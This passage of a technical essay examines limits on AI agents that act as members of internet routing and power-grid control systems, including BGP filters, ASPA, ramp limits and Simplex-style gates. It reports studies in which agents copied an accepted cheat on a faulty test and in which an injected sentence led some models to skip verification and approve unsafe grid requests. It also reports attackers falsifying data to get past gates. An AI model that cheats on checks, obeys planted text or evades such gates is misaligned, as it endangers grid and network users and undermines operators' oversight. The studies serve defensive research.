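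A simple calculation shows why good behaviour by each agent isn't enough. Suppose a grid is 100 megawatts short, and an agent with a large battery supplies whatever is missing. Alone, it fixes the problem in one step. Two such agents that act at the same moment add 200 megawatts and create a surplus of 100. Both then cut 100 megawatts, and the grid is 100 short again. With three agents the error doubles each time. If n agents each correct a share g of the error, every round multiplies the error by

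1 − n × g

so the error shrinks only if n × g is between 0 and 2. No agent can keep to this limit without knowing how many others there are and how strongly they react. Power plants avoid the problem because their governors respond to a frequency change in a fixed proportion, which grid rules set so that the plants share the work.

By this standard, BGP is a weak foundation because it has no built-in guarantee of stability for an agent to preserve. Its stability depends on the conditions that Gao and Rexford described, which come from business habits that the protocol doesn't enforce.

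### Could a mix of agents calm things down?

Agents that differ are less likely to overreact in the same way, and agents that communicate can warn each other or divide the work. Yang and colleagues caution that interaction can make a system safer as well as riskier.

The best direct evidence comes from Vaid's networks. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of the others were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But warnings had to come early, because 82% of agents cheated despite a warning once the cheat had been recorded as accepted.

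Two findings also give some support for using several different models. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a few such agents might have limited the copying. However, Vaid didn't test a mixed team, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5. In the Australian market, the effect of shared software disappeared when no supplier had a large share. Even so, models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

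Communication helps a group agree, but not necessarily on the right answer. In a standard model that Du and Chan describe, each agent keeps moving its estimate towards those of the agents it's connected to. Four agents all connected to each other reach agreement about seven times as fast as four agents in a line. But if one agent never changes its estimate, the others all end up with that estimate, even if it is wrong.

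Agents that can talk to each other might still solve problems that a protocol can't. Du and Chan cite work in which language models resolved deadlocks between robots after conventional coordination stalled. In the three-network example, the agents could notice the cycle, compare their preferences and agree that network 3 keeps its direct link. Network 1 then gets its first choice, network 2 uses its direct link, and the routes settle.

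There seems to be no published test of language-model agents on this problem. Detecting the conflict is probably easier than resolving it. Researchers worked out years ago how a BGP-like protocol could detect it, but they didn't specify how the networks should then resolve it. Network 3 would have to give up its preferred route, and its owner might want to be paid. The agents would also have to reveal preferences that competing companies normally keep secret. In a power market, that openness would be dangerous, because bidding agents that can discuss their preferences can also agree to keep prices high.

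## What limits do the protocols themselves put on a member?

Agents that negotiate with each other may not reach a sensible agreement, so operators also need limits that hold whatever a member decides. Control planes already have many such limits, which together determine a member's blast radius, the largest part of a system that one member's error can harm. Engineers designed most of these limits for careless companies and faulty equipment, but they work the same way on an AI agent because they check the message or its sender, not the reasoning behind it.

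### Lists and caps in BGP

For most of BGP's history, a router without a routing policy accepted every route its neighbours announced and passed on every route it knew. *Default External BGP (EBGP) Route Propagation Behavior without Policies* (Mauch, Snijders and Hankins, 2017) changed the standard so that a router accepts and announces nothing on a session with another network until its operator has written a policy. Not all equipment complies. According to Nokia's *Default external BGP route propagation behavior without policies*, the company's newer interfaces reject all routes by default, but its older command line keeps the old default, which Nokia calls insecure. The rule protects only against a forgotten policy, because a policy that accepts every route also satisfies it.

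BGP has no tighter limit on a small member than a prefix filter, which is a list of the address blocks that a neighbour may announce. Suppose a company holds one /22 block, which has 1,024 addresses, and an AI agent announces the company's routes to its provider. If the provider accepts only that block and parts of it, no mistake by the agent can draw in traffic for anyone else's addresses through that provider.

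Without a check on the routes members announce, one network can divert another's traffic, as happened to YouTube in 2008. Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a more specific route to its addresses. According to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*, Pakistan Telecom's provider, PCCW, accepted the route and passed it on, and YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours.

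A filter can only be as accurate as the list it uses. Large carriers generate their lists from the Internet Routing Registry, which began as an advisory reference. Rigler and Claessens (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of ASPA Implementations*, cite measurements in which more than 18% of long-standing entries in older and third-party databases were out of date. Some carriers also deliberately omit information to hide their business arrangements from competitors. A list helps little between two large carriers that each announce hundreds of thousands of legitimate routes.

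A maximum-prefix limit caps the number of routes a neighbor can announce, so it needs no list of allowed routes. If a company normally announces 4 routes, its provider might set a limit of 20. When the company exceeds the limit, BGP's standard lets the provider's router either discard the extra routes or close the session. This stops a mass leak like the one in 2019, but a single false route stays under the limit.

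### Optus: 90 routers protect themselves

Limits of this kind took the Australian operator Optus offline on 8 November 2023. Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* reports that Optus's parent company, Singtel, upgraded part of its international network that morning. Optus's traffic moved to another connection as planned, but that connection had a different configuration, and far more routes than usual spread through Optus's network.

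At 4:05 am, about 90 Optus routers across the country exceeded a preset limit on routing information and disconnected themselves from the core network. Optus told the Senate that the limits were the manufacturer's default settings, according to a submission quoted in iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. Its chief executive said the engineers hadn't known about them. Cisco, which made the routers, said they had performed as configured.

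Optus had to restart around 100 devices at 14 sites, and declared the outage over at 4 pm. The outage affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers. At least 2,697 emergency calls failed, partly because some 3G towers kept transmitting even though they couldn't carry calls, so nearby phones didn't search for another network.

Each router acted reasonably in protecting itself from an overload. But the routers had the same limit and received the same routes, so the backups disconnected too, much as Germany's solar inverters might have done at 50.2 hertz. A network still needs a limit, since Rogers had none on its core routers and they crashed. The limit is better placed at the gateway where the routes arrive, because a gateway that closes one session leaves the rest of the network running. Optus has since reconfigured its gateway routers to stop large routing changes from spreading, according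 to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

An operator who caps the number of routes an agent can announce should also decide what happens when the agent exceeds the cap. If the router closes the session, a single extra route makes the agent's customers lose all the good routes too. An alarm at a lower threshold would give someone time to investigate first.

### Is the origin right?

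Origin validation rejects routes that contradict the signed RPKI records, which specify who may announce a block and how small the announced pieces may be. The share of announced blocks with a valid record rose from 54.0% in September 2025 to 70.3% a year later, and IPinfo attributes most of the gain to China.

The checks seem to work. IPinfo counted how many of the routers that feed public archives received each route. A typical valid route reached 596 of them, a typical route without a record reached 595, and a typical invalid route reached only two. Some invalid routes were probably never meant to travel far, which would exaggerate the difference.

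Operators' records can also unintentionally limit how far their own routes spread. The Italian company Wind Tre announces 34 routes within its own address space that its records don't allow, 19 of them because the blocks are too small. None of the 34 reaches more than 77 of the archive routers, while the blocks around them reach about 617. An agent that split a block to steer traffic, as DQE's optimiser did, could have its routes limited in the same way.

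Origin validation checks only the last network on the path, so a false route passes if its sender puts the rightful owner's network number there. The Celer Bridge hijack passed this check. Route leaks also pass, because the origin is correct and the only fault is that the route reaches a neighbour that shouldn't have it.

### Roles against route leaks

Suppose a small company buys internet access from two providers, North and South. It should announce only its own addresses to them. If its agent passes North's routes to South, South may send traffic for much of the internet through the company's office connection, because networks usually prefer routes from their customers.

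Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, in *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages*, known as RFC 9234, attribute most such leaks to wrong or missing filters and poor coordination. Their remedy is mostly automatic:

1. Each operator configures whether a neighbour is its customer, provider or peer. The two routers compare these roles when they open the session, and refuse to connect if the roles contradict each other.
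2. When North sends a route to the company, its router attaches a tag called Only to Customer (OTC). If the tag is missing, the company's router adds it on arrival.
3. The company's router doesn't announce a tagged route to South.
4. If it does so anyway, South's router sees a tagged route coming from a customer, treats it as a leak and rejects it.

Step 4 is the useful limit on an AI agent because it doesn't depend on the agent's own speaker. But the tag isn't signed, so a speaker that deleted it could still leak the route.

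Few networks use roles so far. Cloudflare's *BGP Role model* reports that 67 of the thousands of networks connected to Cloudflare set the tag during three months of 2026. Juniper's routers and several open-source programs support it, but Arista's and Nokia's routers don't. ExaBGP, the program that Baker's agent installed in its first session, doesn't support it either.

Cloudflare also announced test routes with the tag and found that it had disappeared from a third of the IPv4 paths. Two of the largest carriers, Arelion and GTT, appeared on nearly all of the paths that lost it. Both confirmed that they removed the tag as a precaution because malformed attributes had closed sessions in earlier incidents. Arelion has since started to preserve it, but GTT was still removing it in August 2026.

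RFC 7606, a 2015 standard, improves on the precaution of closing the session when a router receives a broken attribute. The router instead treats the routes in that message as withdrawn and keeps the session open. Like any format check, this does not stop a wrong route in a valid message.

### Signed lists of providers

In a newer scheme, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), each network publishes a signed list of its providers, and other networks check paths against those lists. The check doesn't rely on a tag that someone along the way can remove.

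If the company leaks North's route to South, South looks up North's list of providers. The company isn't on it, so North can't properly have passed the route up to the company, and South rejects it. APNIC (2026) shows that the same lookup catches many forged origins. A sender that pretends to be directly connected to a network fails the check if that network's list doesn't name the sender as a provider. The sender could insert one of the real providers into the path, but this makes the path longer, so other networks are less likely to choose it, and it works only if that provider hasn't published its own list.

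Networks further away can check too. A proper path climbs from customer to provider, crosses at most one link between peers, and then descends from provider to customer. Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026), in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, turn this into arithmetic. Let N be the number of networks on the path, U the most that could belong to the climb, and D the most that could belong to the descent. The path is invalid if

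U + D < N

If South accepts the leak and passes it to a customer, the path runs from the origin through North and the company to South, so N is 4. The climb can include the origin and North but not the company, because the company isn't on North's list, so U is 2. Counting back from the other end, the descent includes only South, because the company isn't on South's list either, so D is 1. U and D add up to 3, which is less than N, so the customer rejects the route. If North had sent the route directly to South as a peer, N would be 3 and the route would pass.

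If South had published no list, the customer couldn't rule out that the company is South's provider. The result would be "unknown", which the draft recommends treating like "valid". Networks can therefore adopt ASPA gradually, but each missing list leaves a gap in the checks.

ASPA is still a draft, though routers and registries already support it. The number of networks with a published list grew from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review*. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted 4,136 on 16 November 2026, or roughly 4 or 5% of the internet's networks. Several of the largest carriers have published lists, including Cogent, Arelion and AT&T. Hurricane Electric hasn't, although 621 other networks name it as a provider. The scheme also depends on networks checking paths against the lists, and APNIC reported in July 2026 that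 few were doing so.

Rigler and Claessens tested the two main open-source implementations, BIRD and OpenBGPD, on 762,234 announcements, and both programs gave the same result for every one. The check has one mode for routes from customers and peers and another for routes from providers. On a large set of real routes, the customer mode rejected about 25% and the provider mode rejected 0.1%. BIRD's users choose the mode by hand, so one wrong setting could make a network discard about a quarter of the routes its provider offers.

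An outdated list can also lead other networks to reject a legitimate route. For example, an agent might respond to an outage by switching to an emergency provider that isn't on its network's list. Azimov and colleagues recommend listing standby providers in advance.

### What gets through

The BGP limits overlap, so an operator can ask which of them would catch a particular mistake by an agent.

| Agent's mistake | Limits that can catch it | Gets through if |
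|---|---|---|
| Announces another company's block as its own | Prefix filter, origin validation | The filter list is wrong and the block has no signed record |
| Does the same with the owner's number at the end of the path | Prefix filter, ASPA | The filter list is wrong and the owner has published no provider list |
| Passes one provider's routes to another | Prefix filter, maximum-prefix limit, roles, ASPA | The filter list is wrong, the first provider has published no provider list, and the leak is small and untagged |
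| Announces a very small part of its own block | Origin validation | The signed record allows blocks of that size |
| Withdraws its own working routes | None | Always |
| Sends traffic over a link that is about to fail | None | Always |

These limits protect other networks from the member but do almost nothing to protect the member's own network. An agent that runs a hospital's routing could take the hospital offline without sending any message that a neighbouring network would have reason to reject.

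### No filters inside a link-state area

OSPF has much weaker limits because its routers need identical maps to avoid loops. A router therefore can't filter what another member of the same area floods. (An area is a part of the network whose routers share one detailed map.)

OSPF includes one cross-check. A router uses a link between two others only if both ends report it, so an agent at B can't get other routers to use a false link to C unless C reports it too. But B alone sets the costs of its links and decides which address blocks to report as directly attached. If B wrongly reported a block that belongs to an office behind D, the other routers would add it to their maps, and some would send the office's traffic to B.

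Any member of an OSPF area can disrupt at least the whole area. The limit therefore has to be set at the area's edge, where border routers summarise its routes for the rest of the network and can leave some out. An operator could give the agent a small area of its own, or keep it out of OSPF and connect it over BGP with a prefix filter.

### PEERING: a filtered connection to the real internet

PEERING, a testbed run by several universities, has enforced limits on researchers' use of BGP for years. It has its own network numbers and address blocks, and its routers at universities and internet exchange points hold BGP sessions with real networks. Outside researchers propose an experiment and, if the operators approve it, receive some of the addresses and connect their own software.

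That software never connects directly to the outside networks. PEERING's routers sit in between and pass on a route only if it is for addresses assigned to the experiment and names a permitted origin. A researcher can therefore make mistakes with those addresses but can't announce someone else's, such as YouTube's. The routers also limit how often an experiment can change its routes, and unusual features, such as rarely used attributes, need separate permission.

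The testbed has caused disruption despite its filters. In January 2019, researchers used PEERING to announce routes with an attribute that the standards reserve for development. The messages were valid, but a bug in the routing program FRRouting made some routers elsewhere close their sessions. The researchers paused the experiment, resumed it after the developers released a fix, and cancelled it when operators complained again.

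PEERING is the closest thing to a working sandbox for an agent that speaks BGP, because its neighbours and timers are real. There seems to be no published experiment with a language-model agent on it. Such an experiment would reveal little about how well an agent serves customers, because no customers depend on the test addresses.

### Ramps and offers on the grid

A power plant registers a maximum output and usually a ramp rate, which limits how fast it may change its output. Suppose an agent controls a 200-megawatt battery discharging at full output and wrongly decides to stop. The battery could stop in under a second, but a ramp limit of 20 megawatts a minute makes it take 10 minutes. In that time, a market that dispatches every five minutes could call on other plants twice.

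The limit belongs in the battery's own control equipment, where the agent can't override it. It also needs an exception for frequency emergencies, when the grid needs batteries to respond quickly. Because the limit applies to each plant separately, 50 such batteries following the same model can still withdraw 1,000 megawatts in a minute.

Market operators check offers as well. Their software rejects an offer for more power than the plant can produce. In the organised US markets, an offer above $1,000 per megawatt-hour counts only if the operator has verified the costs behind it. If a plant could push up the price by itself, some operators also replace its offers with an estimate of what its power costs to produce.

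These checks work better for a gas plant, whose fuel has a known price, than for a battery. Selling a battery's energy now mostly costs the owner the chance to sell it later at a higher price, and that later price has to be forecast. The offers from the Australian batteries that held back power when their rivals used the same software were valid, and no limit on price or quantity would have caught them.

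### How much should one controller hold?

Grid operators keep enough fast reserve to replace the largest loss they expect from a single event. Continental Europe plans for 3,000 megawatts, roughly two large nuclear units, and Great Britain for about 1,800. This sets in advance how large a loss the system should be able to survive.

The lists behind these figures mainly contain plants and lines. An AI agent that controls a hundred batteries in different towns doesn't look like a single unit, but if one error can stop them all, it is one for this purpose. Its batteries should then fit within the reserve, and the sum is less generous than it looks. A battery that switches from discharging to charging changes the balance by twice its capacity. Under a 3,000-megawatt reserve, one controller could therefore hold at most

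3,000 / 2 = 1,500 megawatts

of batteries that can reverse at full power.

Even that assumes nothing else has gone wrong when the agent fails. Suppose a 2,000-megawatt plant trips, the price jumps, and the agent mistakes the jump for a data error and reverses its batteries. The reserve now has to cover both losses, which leaves only 1,000 megawatts for the agent, or 500 megawatts of batteries. If losing the largest plant would use up the whole reserve, nothing remains for the agent. A sensible cap is therefore well below half the reserve, unless the operator buys more reserve to cover the agent.

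Treating the reserve as a safe allowance is risky, as the Iberian blackout showed. Spain had lost only about 2,000 megawatts when the collapse became unstoppable, because the problem was high voltage, which power reserves don't fix. Local limits on lines and voltage may allow a controller much less than the grid-wide figure.

The cap should also apply to the total capacity that could fail together. Ten owners with 300 megawatts each would meet a per-owner cap, but if their agents use the same model and react alike, they act as a single controller of 3,000 megawatts. Grid operators would have to know which model each agent uses, and owners don't normally report that.

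### Members without a vote

Many Raft systems let a computer join as a learner, which receives every log entry but doesn't vote. The leader doesn't count a learner's acknowledgements towards a majority. A learner therefore can't block a decision or help elect a leader, however slow or faulty it is.

etcd added learners in 2019 to make joining safer. Suppose one member of a group of three has failed. The other two are still a majority. The operator adds a replacement as a full voter, but with a wrong address, so it never responds. The group now has four members and needs three votes, and only two members work. It can't even remove the new member, because removal is also a decision that needs three votes. If the replacement joins as a learner, the group still needs two votes and carries on, and the operator can correct the address.

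An agent that only needs to read the group's records could stay a learner permanently. This would limit its role in reaching agreement, but it could still influence what the group agrees to by sending requests like any other client.

Raft also restricts how membership changes. In the simpler of its two methods, the group adds or removes only one voter at a time, because members learn of a change at different moments and some may still be using the old membership list. With three voters a majority is two, and with four it's three. Since 2 + 3 is more than 4, an old majority and a new one always share a member. If the group went from three voters to five at once, two members using the old list could elect one leader while the other three, using the new list, elected another.

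The rule of changing one member at a time keeps the group consistent during a change but doesn't test the new member. An operator can follow this rule while replacing three of five members with agents that run the same model, which gives that model a majority.

### Penalties for failing together

Ethereum's protocol makes shared failures expensive. Each validator's owner deposits money, and the protocol takes part of it if the validator signs contradictory votes, a penalty known as slashing. A small deduction comes at once. About 18 days later comes a second one, which depends on how many others were slashed in the surrounding weeks. The share of the deposit that each of them loses is roughly

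3 × (deposits slashed in the period) / (all deposits)

up to the whole deposit. If validators with 1% of all deposits are slashed, each loses about 3%. With 10%, each loses 30%, and with a third or more, they lose everything.

The formula penalises a mistake more heavily when many members make it. This gives owners a reason to avoid the software or model that everyone else uses, without anyone having to measure how much their errors overlap. But it penalises members for contradicting themselves, not for bad judgement. On Holesky, voting for the invalid block was not in itself an offence, though switching to the correct chain afterwards could be.

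Power markets have a milder version of this. In much of Europe, an owner who delivers less power than promised pays an imbalance price, which tends to rise when many others fall short at once. This gives these owners some reason not to run the same agent as their neighbours, if they know which agent their neighbours run.

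## Can a conventional program stand between the agent and the protocol?

Yes, a conventional program can act as a gate that examines an agent's proposed action and can refuse it before it takes effect. A gate can stop some mistakes that other networks have no reason to reject. For example, a neighbour's prefix filter checks which addresses a member announces, but it doesn't check whether the member has just moved its own traffic onto a link that can't carry it. A gate can check this before the traffic moves. However, a gate that relies on the same faulty measurements as the agent will approve the same mistakes.

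### Three designs

Suppose an agent is responsible for the cost of B's link to D in the four-router network. Its operator could set this up in three ways.

In the simplest design, the model both chooses what to announce and announces it. It picks a cost of 1, and B's speaker immediately floods the new description. The advantage is that the model can act on any evidence it finds, including evidence that nobody thought to write into a rule. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites field trials in which agents running on local open models set up services and recovered from failures within minutes. Those agents worked through management tools, though, so they weren't members of a control plane.

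Alternatively, the model can propose each change to a gate, a conventional program that recomputes every router's paths with the new cost, adds up the traffic on each link, and passes the change to B's speaker only if no link would exceed its capacity. The operator then has to trust a fairly small program, and can keep using it when the model changes or when someone manipulates the model.

In the third design, the model writes a program that sets the link's cost based on a measurement such as its error rate. Engineers test the program and install it on B, and the model is not involved the next time the link has problems. The program always gives the same output for the same input, and it runs on routers that lack the hardware for a language model.

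### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers were working on the second design long before language models existed. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a way for factories to upgrade control software without risking a shutdown. It gives the example of a line manager who refused a proven improvement because the last change to the code had stopped production. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote doesn't remove that risk, because every copy has the same bugs. Voting also makes upgrades awkward, since the old copies outvote an upgraded minority, while an upgraded majority can outvote the rest even when the upgrade has a bug.

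Their architecture, Simplex, combines a complex controller that nobody can prove is safe with a simple one that engineers have verified but that performs worse. The complex controller runs the system until the system nears the edge of its safe range, and then a switch gives control to the simple one. At demonstrations, the team invited the audience to insert bugs into software that was balancing a pendulum. According to the report, the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

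In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified program restricts it to rearranging the items and then checks, in one pass through the list, that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program does the sorting, so the final list is correct even if the fast program never sorts correctly.

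Controlling a machine is harder, because there is often no quick way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha proposes a weaker check, which rejects any command that might take the system outside the range where it stays stable and accepts all others. The Boeing 777 works roughly like this. Its normal flight software is complex, while its backup uses the 747's control laws, which airlines had relied on for over 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

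A gate on a power grid would need the same rule. Suppose a battery's owner has promised 100 megawatts from 6 to 8 pm, and a simple program takes over if the agent fails. That program needs the battery to hold 200 megawatt-hours at 6 pm. If the agent proposes a sale at 5:30 that would leave only 150 megawatt-hours, the gate should reject it even though the sale breaks no limit at that moment, because the simple program could no longer deliver the promised power.

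It's less clear what the simple controller should be in a routing network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, and its fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Routers have no equivalent that works everywhere. Keeping the old link cost is the obvious choice, but it doesn't help if the link is already overloaded. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe, which would help operators who can't prove much about a whole network.

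Sha also requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part or the software that switches between them. NetClaw's rule about approved change requests doesn't meet this condition, because the model itself has to read and obey the rule. *GURU* (2026), a design for engineering and operations, comes closer. Its agents propose, validated solvers serve as the trusted tier, and a separate rules engine decides between them.

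### TwinGridShield: checking the consequences

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built a gate for agents that send commands to a power grid. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so every command has to pass through the gate:

1. The gate accepts only four kinds of command, which are to change a generator's output, disconnect a line, cut off some customers, or do nothing. It checks that the named equipment exists and the numbers are in range.
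2. It applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates how power would flow.
3. It checks that the grid stays in one piece, that no line or generator exceeds its limit, and that the command doesn't cut off too many customers or too much critical load.
4. If every check passes, it releases the command. Otherwise it does nothing, lists the limits that the command would break, and refers the case to an operator or a separately certified controller.

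The test grid was a standard one with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 lines. Rafy ran 1,000 trials, half of them simulating an attack on the agent. The commands came from a random program rather than a language model. The program was set to propose a harmful command 84% of the time under attack and 6% of the time otherwise, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real agent would propose one.

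Under attack, the program proposed 421 harmful commands. Checking only their form stopped none of them, because they were all correctly written. A filter that searched the agent's input for suspicious phrases stopped half. TwinGridShield stopped all 421, as well as the 40 harmful commands in the trials without an attack, and blocked no harmless commands.

The perfect score confirms only that the gate followed its own rule, as Rafy acknowledges, because the study used the same grid model, data and limits to decide which commands were harmful and to run the gate. In the more informative experiment, Rafy gave the gate wrong data. When its figures for customers' demand were off by up to 20%, it released 5.63% of the harmful commands. When the lines could carry 20% less than its records showed, it released 30.09%. Errors in demand partly cancel out across the grid, but overstated line limits all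 make the gate too permissive. If a line is recorded as able to carry 100 megawatts but can safely carry only 80, the gate will approve a command that puts 90 on it.

The gate's model also leaves out voltage, so the gate could not have detected the voltage problem that caused the April 2025 blackout in Spain.

### When the agent and the gate share the same wrong data

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a local grid with 26 solar systems to study what happens when someone falsifies the measurements. Solar power raises the voltage nearby, so the operator sometimes limits the systems' output. When an agent asks to lift a limit, a gate calculates whether the voltage would stay within 5% of its nominal value.

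The grid has few sensors of its own, so the gate's estimate of the voltage depends heavily on what the solar systems report through their manufacturers' cloud services, and there is little other data to check those reports against. The agent uses the same estimate. Xia simulated an attacker who altered the reports just enough to make unsafe requests look safe, and compared several gates on requests that were all close to the limit.

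| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, falsified solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong wiring records | Safe requests refused, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid model with tests for bad data | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Same, asking the solar systems again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Same, plus up to four customers' meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Same, plus meters and a trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

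With correct data, the first gate approved only 3% of unsafe requests. A safety margin wide enough to help against the attack made the gate useless, because it also refused every safe request. Asking the same source twice barely helped.

Xia proposes getting evidence from a source the attacker doesn't control. The gate selects up to four points where lifting the limit as requested should raise the voltage most, reads customers' smart meters there, and adds the predicted rise to each reading. It refuses the request if any total exceeds the maximum allowed voltage. Otherwise, it can lift the limit partway and compare the actual change in voltage with the prediction.

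The gate blocked more unsafe requests when it checked the meters directly than when Xia fed the same four readings into the general voltage estimate, where the false solar data mostly outweighed them. With both methods tuned to refuse about the same number of safe requests, the direct check let through 8% of unsafe requests and the estimate let through 32%.

Attackers who knew about the new gate did better. At first they got 87% of unsafe requests past it, because its predicted voltage rise still depended on what the solar systems reported. Xia changed the gate to use the operator's own settings instead, and the figure fell to 20%.

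The remedy also helps less against ordinary mistakes. Local grids deliver power on three conductors, called phases, and the records sometimes assign a solar installation to the wrong one. The smart meters' records can contain the same mistake, so they aren't independent evidence of the correct phase.

A gate for B's link would have a similar limitation. It could recompute the paths and confirm that no link would be overloaded, but if it relied on the agent's report that the link is sound, it would approve a cost of 1 even if the technician had replaced the wrong part. To catch that mistake, it would need its own evidence, such as the link's error counter or test packets.

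### Agents that checked without a gate

Xia's study also contains the best evidence for letting the model decide alone. Xia gave three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) tools for reading the estimate and the meters, but no instructions to compare them and no gate. A script that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request under attack. The models usually read the meters, detected the discrepancy, and reduced, rejected or escalated the request. None of the 174 unsafe requests in these runs ended in a violation.

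This habit weakened when one sentence added to the data said that verification wasn't required. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. Wrong wiring records caused five more violations, four by Haiku and one by Sonnet. The gate would have prevented seven of the eight violations and caused no new ones if it had been applied to all the agents' decisions.

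In another experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool, and they did so in at least 93% of cases. Making the call compulsory didn't reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones were requests that the gate had wrongly approved. For a careful agent, then, a compulsory gate mainly protects against the occasional sentence that persuades it not to check.

I wouldn't take the 174 cases as proof that an agent can do without a gate. They come from one family of models, and the attackers didn't adapt to the agents' checks. Zero failures in 174 is also statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. At that rate, an agent that received 200 such requests a day would commit about four violations a day. The agents' caution also meant that they allowed only 68 to 76% of the solar output that was safe to release, while the trusting script with the gate allowed 96%.

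### Letting the model write the program

Eckert and Clemm propose the third design in their July 2026 Internet-Draft. They compare current practice, in which a model operates an otherwise unchanged network, to putting a robot in the driver's seat of a normal car. They object that letting a model make live decisions brings the unpredictable complexity of the whole model into the network. Engineers can test a model on any number of cases and still not know how it will respond to the next one. With a conventional program, they can not only run tests but also inspect the internal steps and sometimes prove that the program has a certain property.

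The draft's development centre includes a simulated network made of virtual copies of the operator's routers, where the model can find out what breaks and fix it. Eckert and Clemm expect a model to make more mistakes than an experienced programmer, but they think automated trial and error makes up for this. Their expectation about mistakes may already be out of date. The finished software could start as a modified version of a router's existing BGP program, with the old version kept as a fallback.

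The draft leaves open whether models could make live decisions in some settings. It describes an architecture but doesn't test it, and it gives no figures for how often such software would fail.

### Does generated code remove the risk?

Putting a conventional program between the agent and the protocol removes some risks entirely, such as instructions hidden in a neighbour's message and overnight changes by a model provider. Engineers can look for other risks during testing, when they have more time to catch them than at the moment of decision.

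Whether they do depends on how closely the simulation matches the real network. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) had AI agents write software that predicts how routers choose routes. The agents first followed the published standard for route reflectors, but the routing program FRRouting, as the test environment modelled it, compares two properties of a route in the opposite order from the standard. The agents corrected their code only after a separate test generator produced cases where the prediction was wrong. A control program tested only against the standard would have passed, and might then have chosen different routes from the routers around it. Eckert and Clemm sensibly address this by using the routers' own software in the simulation.

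A bug in generated code also affects every router that runs it. If 500 routers run the same program and it misreads a rare kind of error, all 500 may raise their routing costs at once, much as Germany's solar inverters could all have switched off at 50.2 hertz. The live model's mistakes would probably be more scattered. *GURU* notes that experience with digital controls in nuclear plants points to faults shared by identical copies as the main common-cause concern, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

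Most of the devices in the routing and grid failures ran conventional programs that worked as designed. Code generated by the agent would be another such program. Using it makes the agent's part of the system as testable as the rest, which is a real improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that similar failures won't happen.

The benefit also depends on how often the model rewrites the program. Engineers can study each new version if the model issues one a year. But if it issues one every night and automated tests, rather than engineers, approve it, the model is in effect making live decisions again.

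### The authority to commit

In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed systems that use language models to run networks. For them, the important distinction is between preparing a change and having the authority to commit it, meaning to approve it for the live network. The model may interpret a request, gather logs and draft a new configuration, while established systems still handle checks, authorisation, gradual rollout and rollback.

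The systems in the review mostly stay within that line. Some diagnose faults and leave the action to people. Others, such as Confucius, which has run in production for two years, carry out approved procedures step by step and check any operation that could change the network. In a third group, the model writes a goal or constraint, and a conventional solver or controller works out what to do. The review, published in August 2026, concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support giving agents direct authority over live networks from start to finish. It also recommends keeping models out of fast control loops, where their response times would be a problem anyway.

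Even some enthusiasts for agents want conventional software to check what they do. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) argues that agents should coordinate mobile networks, but treats everything they produce as a proposal that conventional software must verify. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) calls this boundary a "verification wall" and says no change may bypass it. This agreement shows how designers think such systems should work, but it isn't evidence that the checks catch enough bad changes.

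Standing membership is hard to reconcile with this line, because a member commits a change by sending a message. If a model controls the speaker directly, as in NetClaw, it has commit authority regardless of its instructions. Adding a gate takes that authority away from the model only for changes the gate can reject. If the gate checks only that an address block belongs to the operator, the model still decides how traffic reaches that block.

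### Delay and refused actions

The calculation itself takes almost no time. TwinGridShield finished 95% of its checks within 0.44 milliseconds, though on a very small grid. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates for agents, measured an average of 3 microseconds per decision. It also tested a second language model as the checker, which needed a model call for every decision. Collecting independent evidence is much slower. Reading a smart meter on request takes minutes, which is acceptable for lifting a limit on solar output but not for responding to a falling frequency. Xia suggests reading the meters only for requests that come close to the limit.

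Refusing good actions can be a bigger cost, especially in an emergency. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, started a simulated grid with lines already overloaded, so that the agent needed several actions to fix it. They compared four arrangements over 21 attempts:

| Gate approves an action if | Recovered |
|---|---|
| No gate | 1 of 21 |
| No overload remains afterwards | 0 of 21 |
| The total overload doesn't grow, give or take a tolerance | 9 of 21 at best |
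| No new line is overloaded and no overloaded line gets noticeably worse | 21 of 21 |

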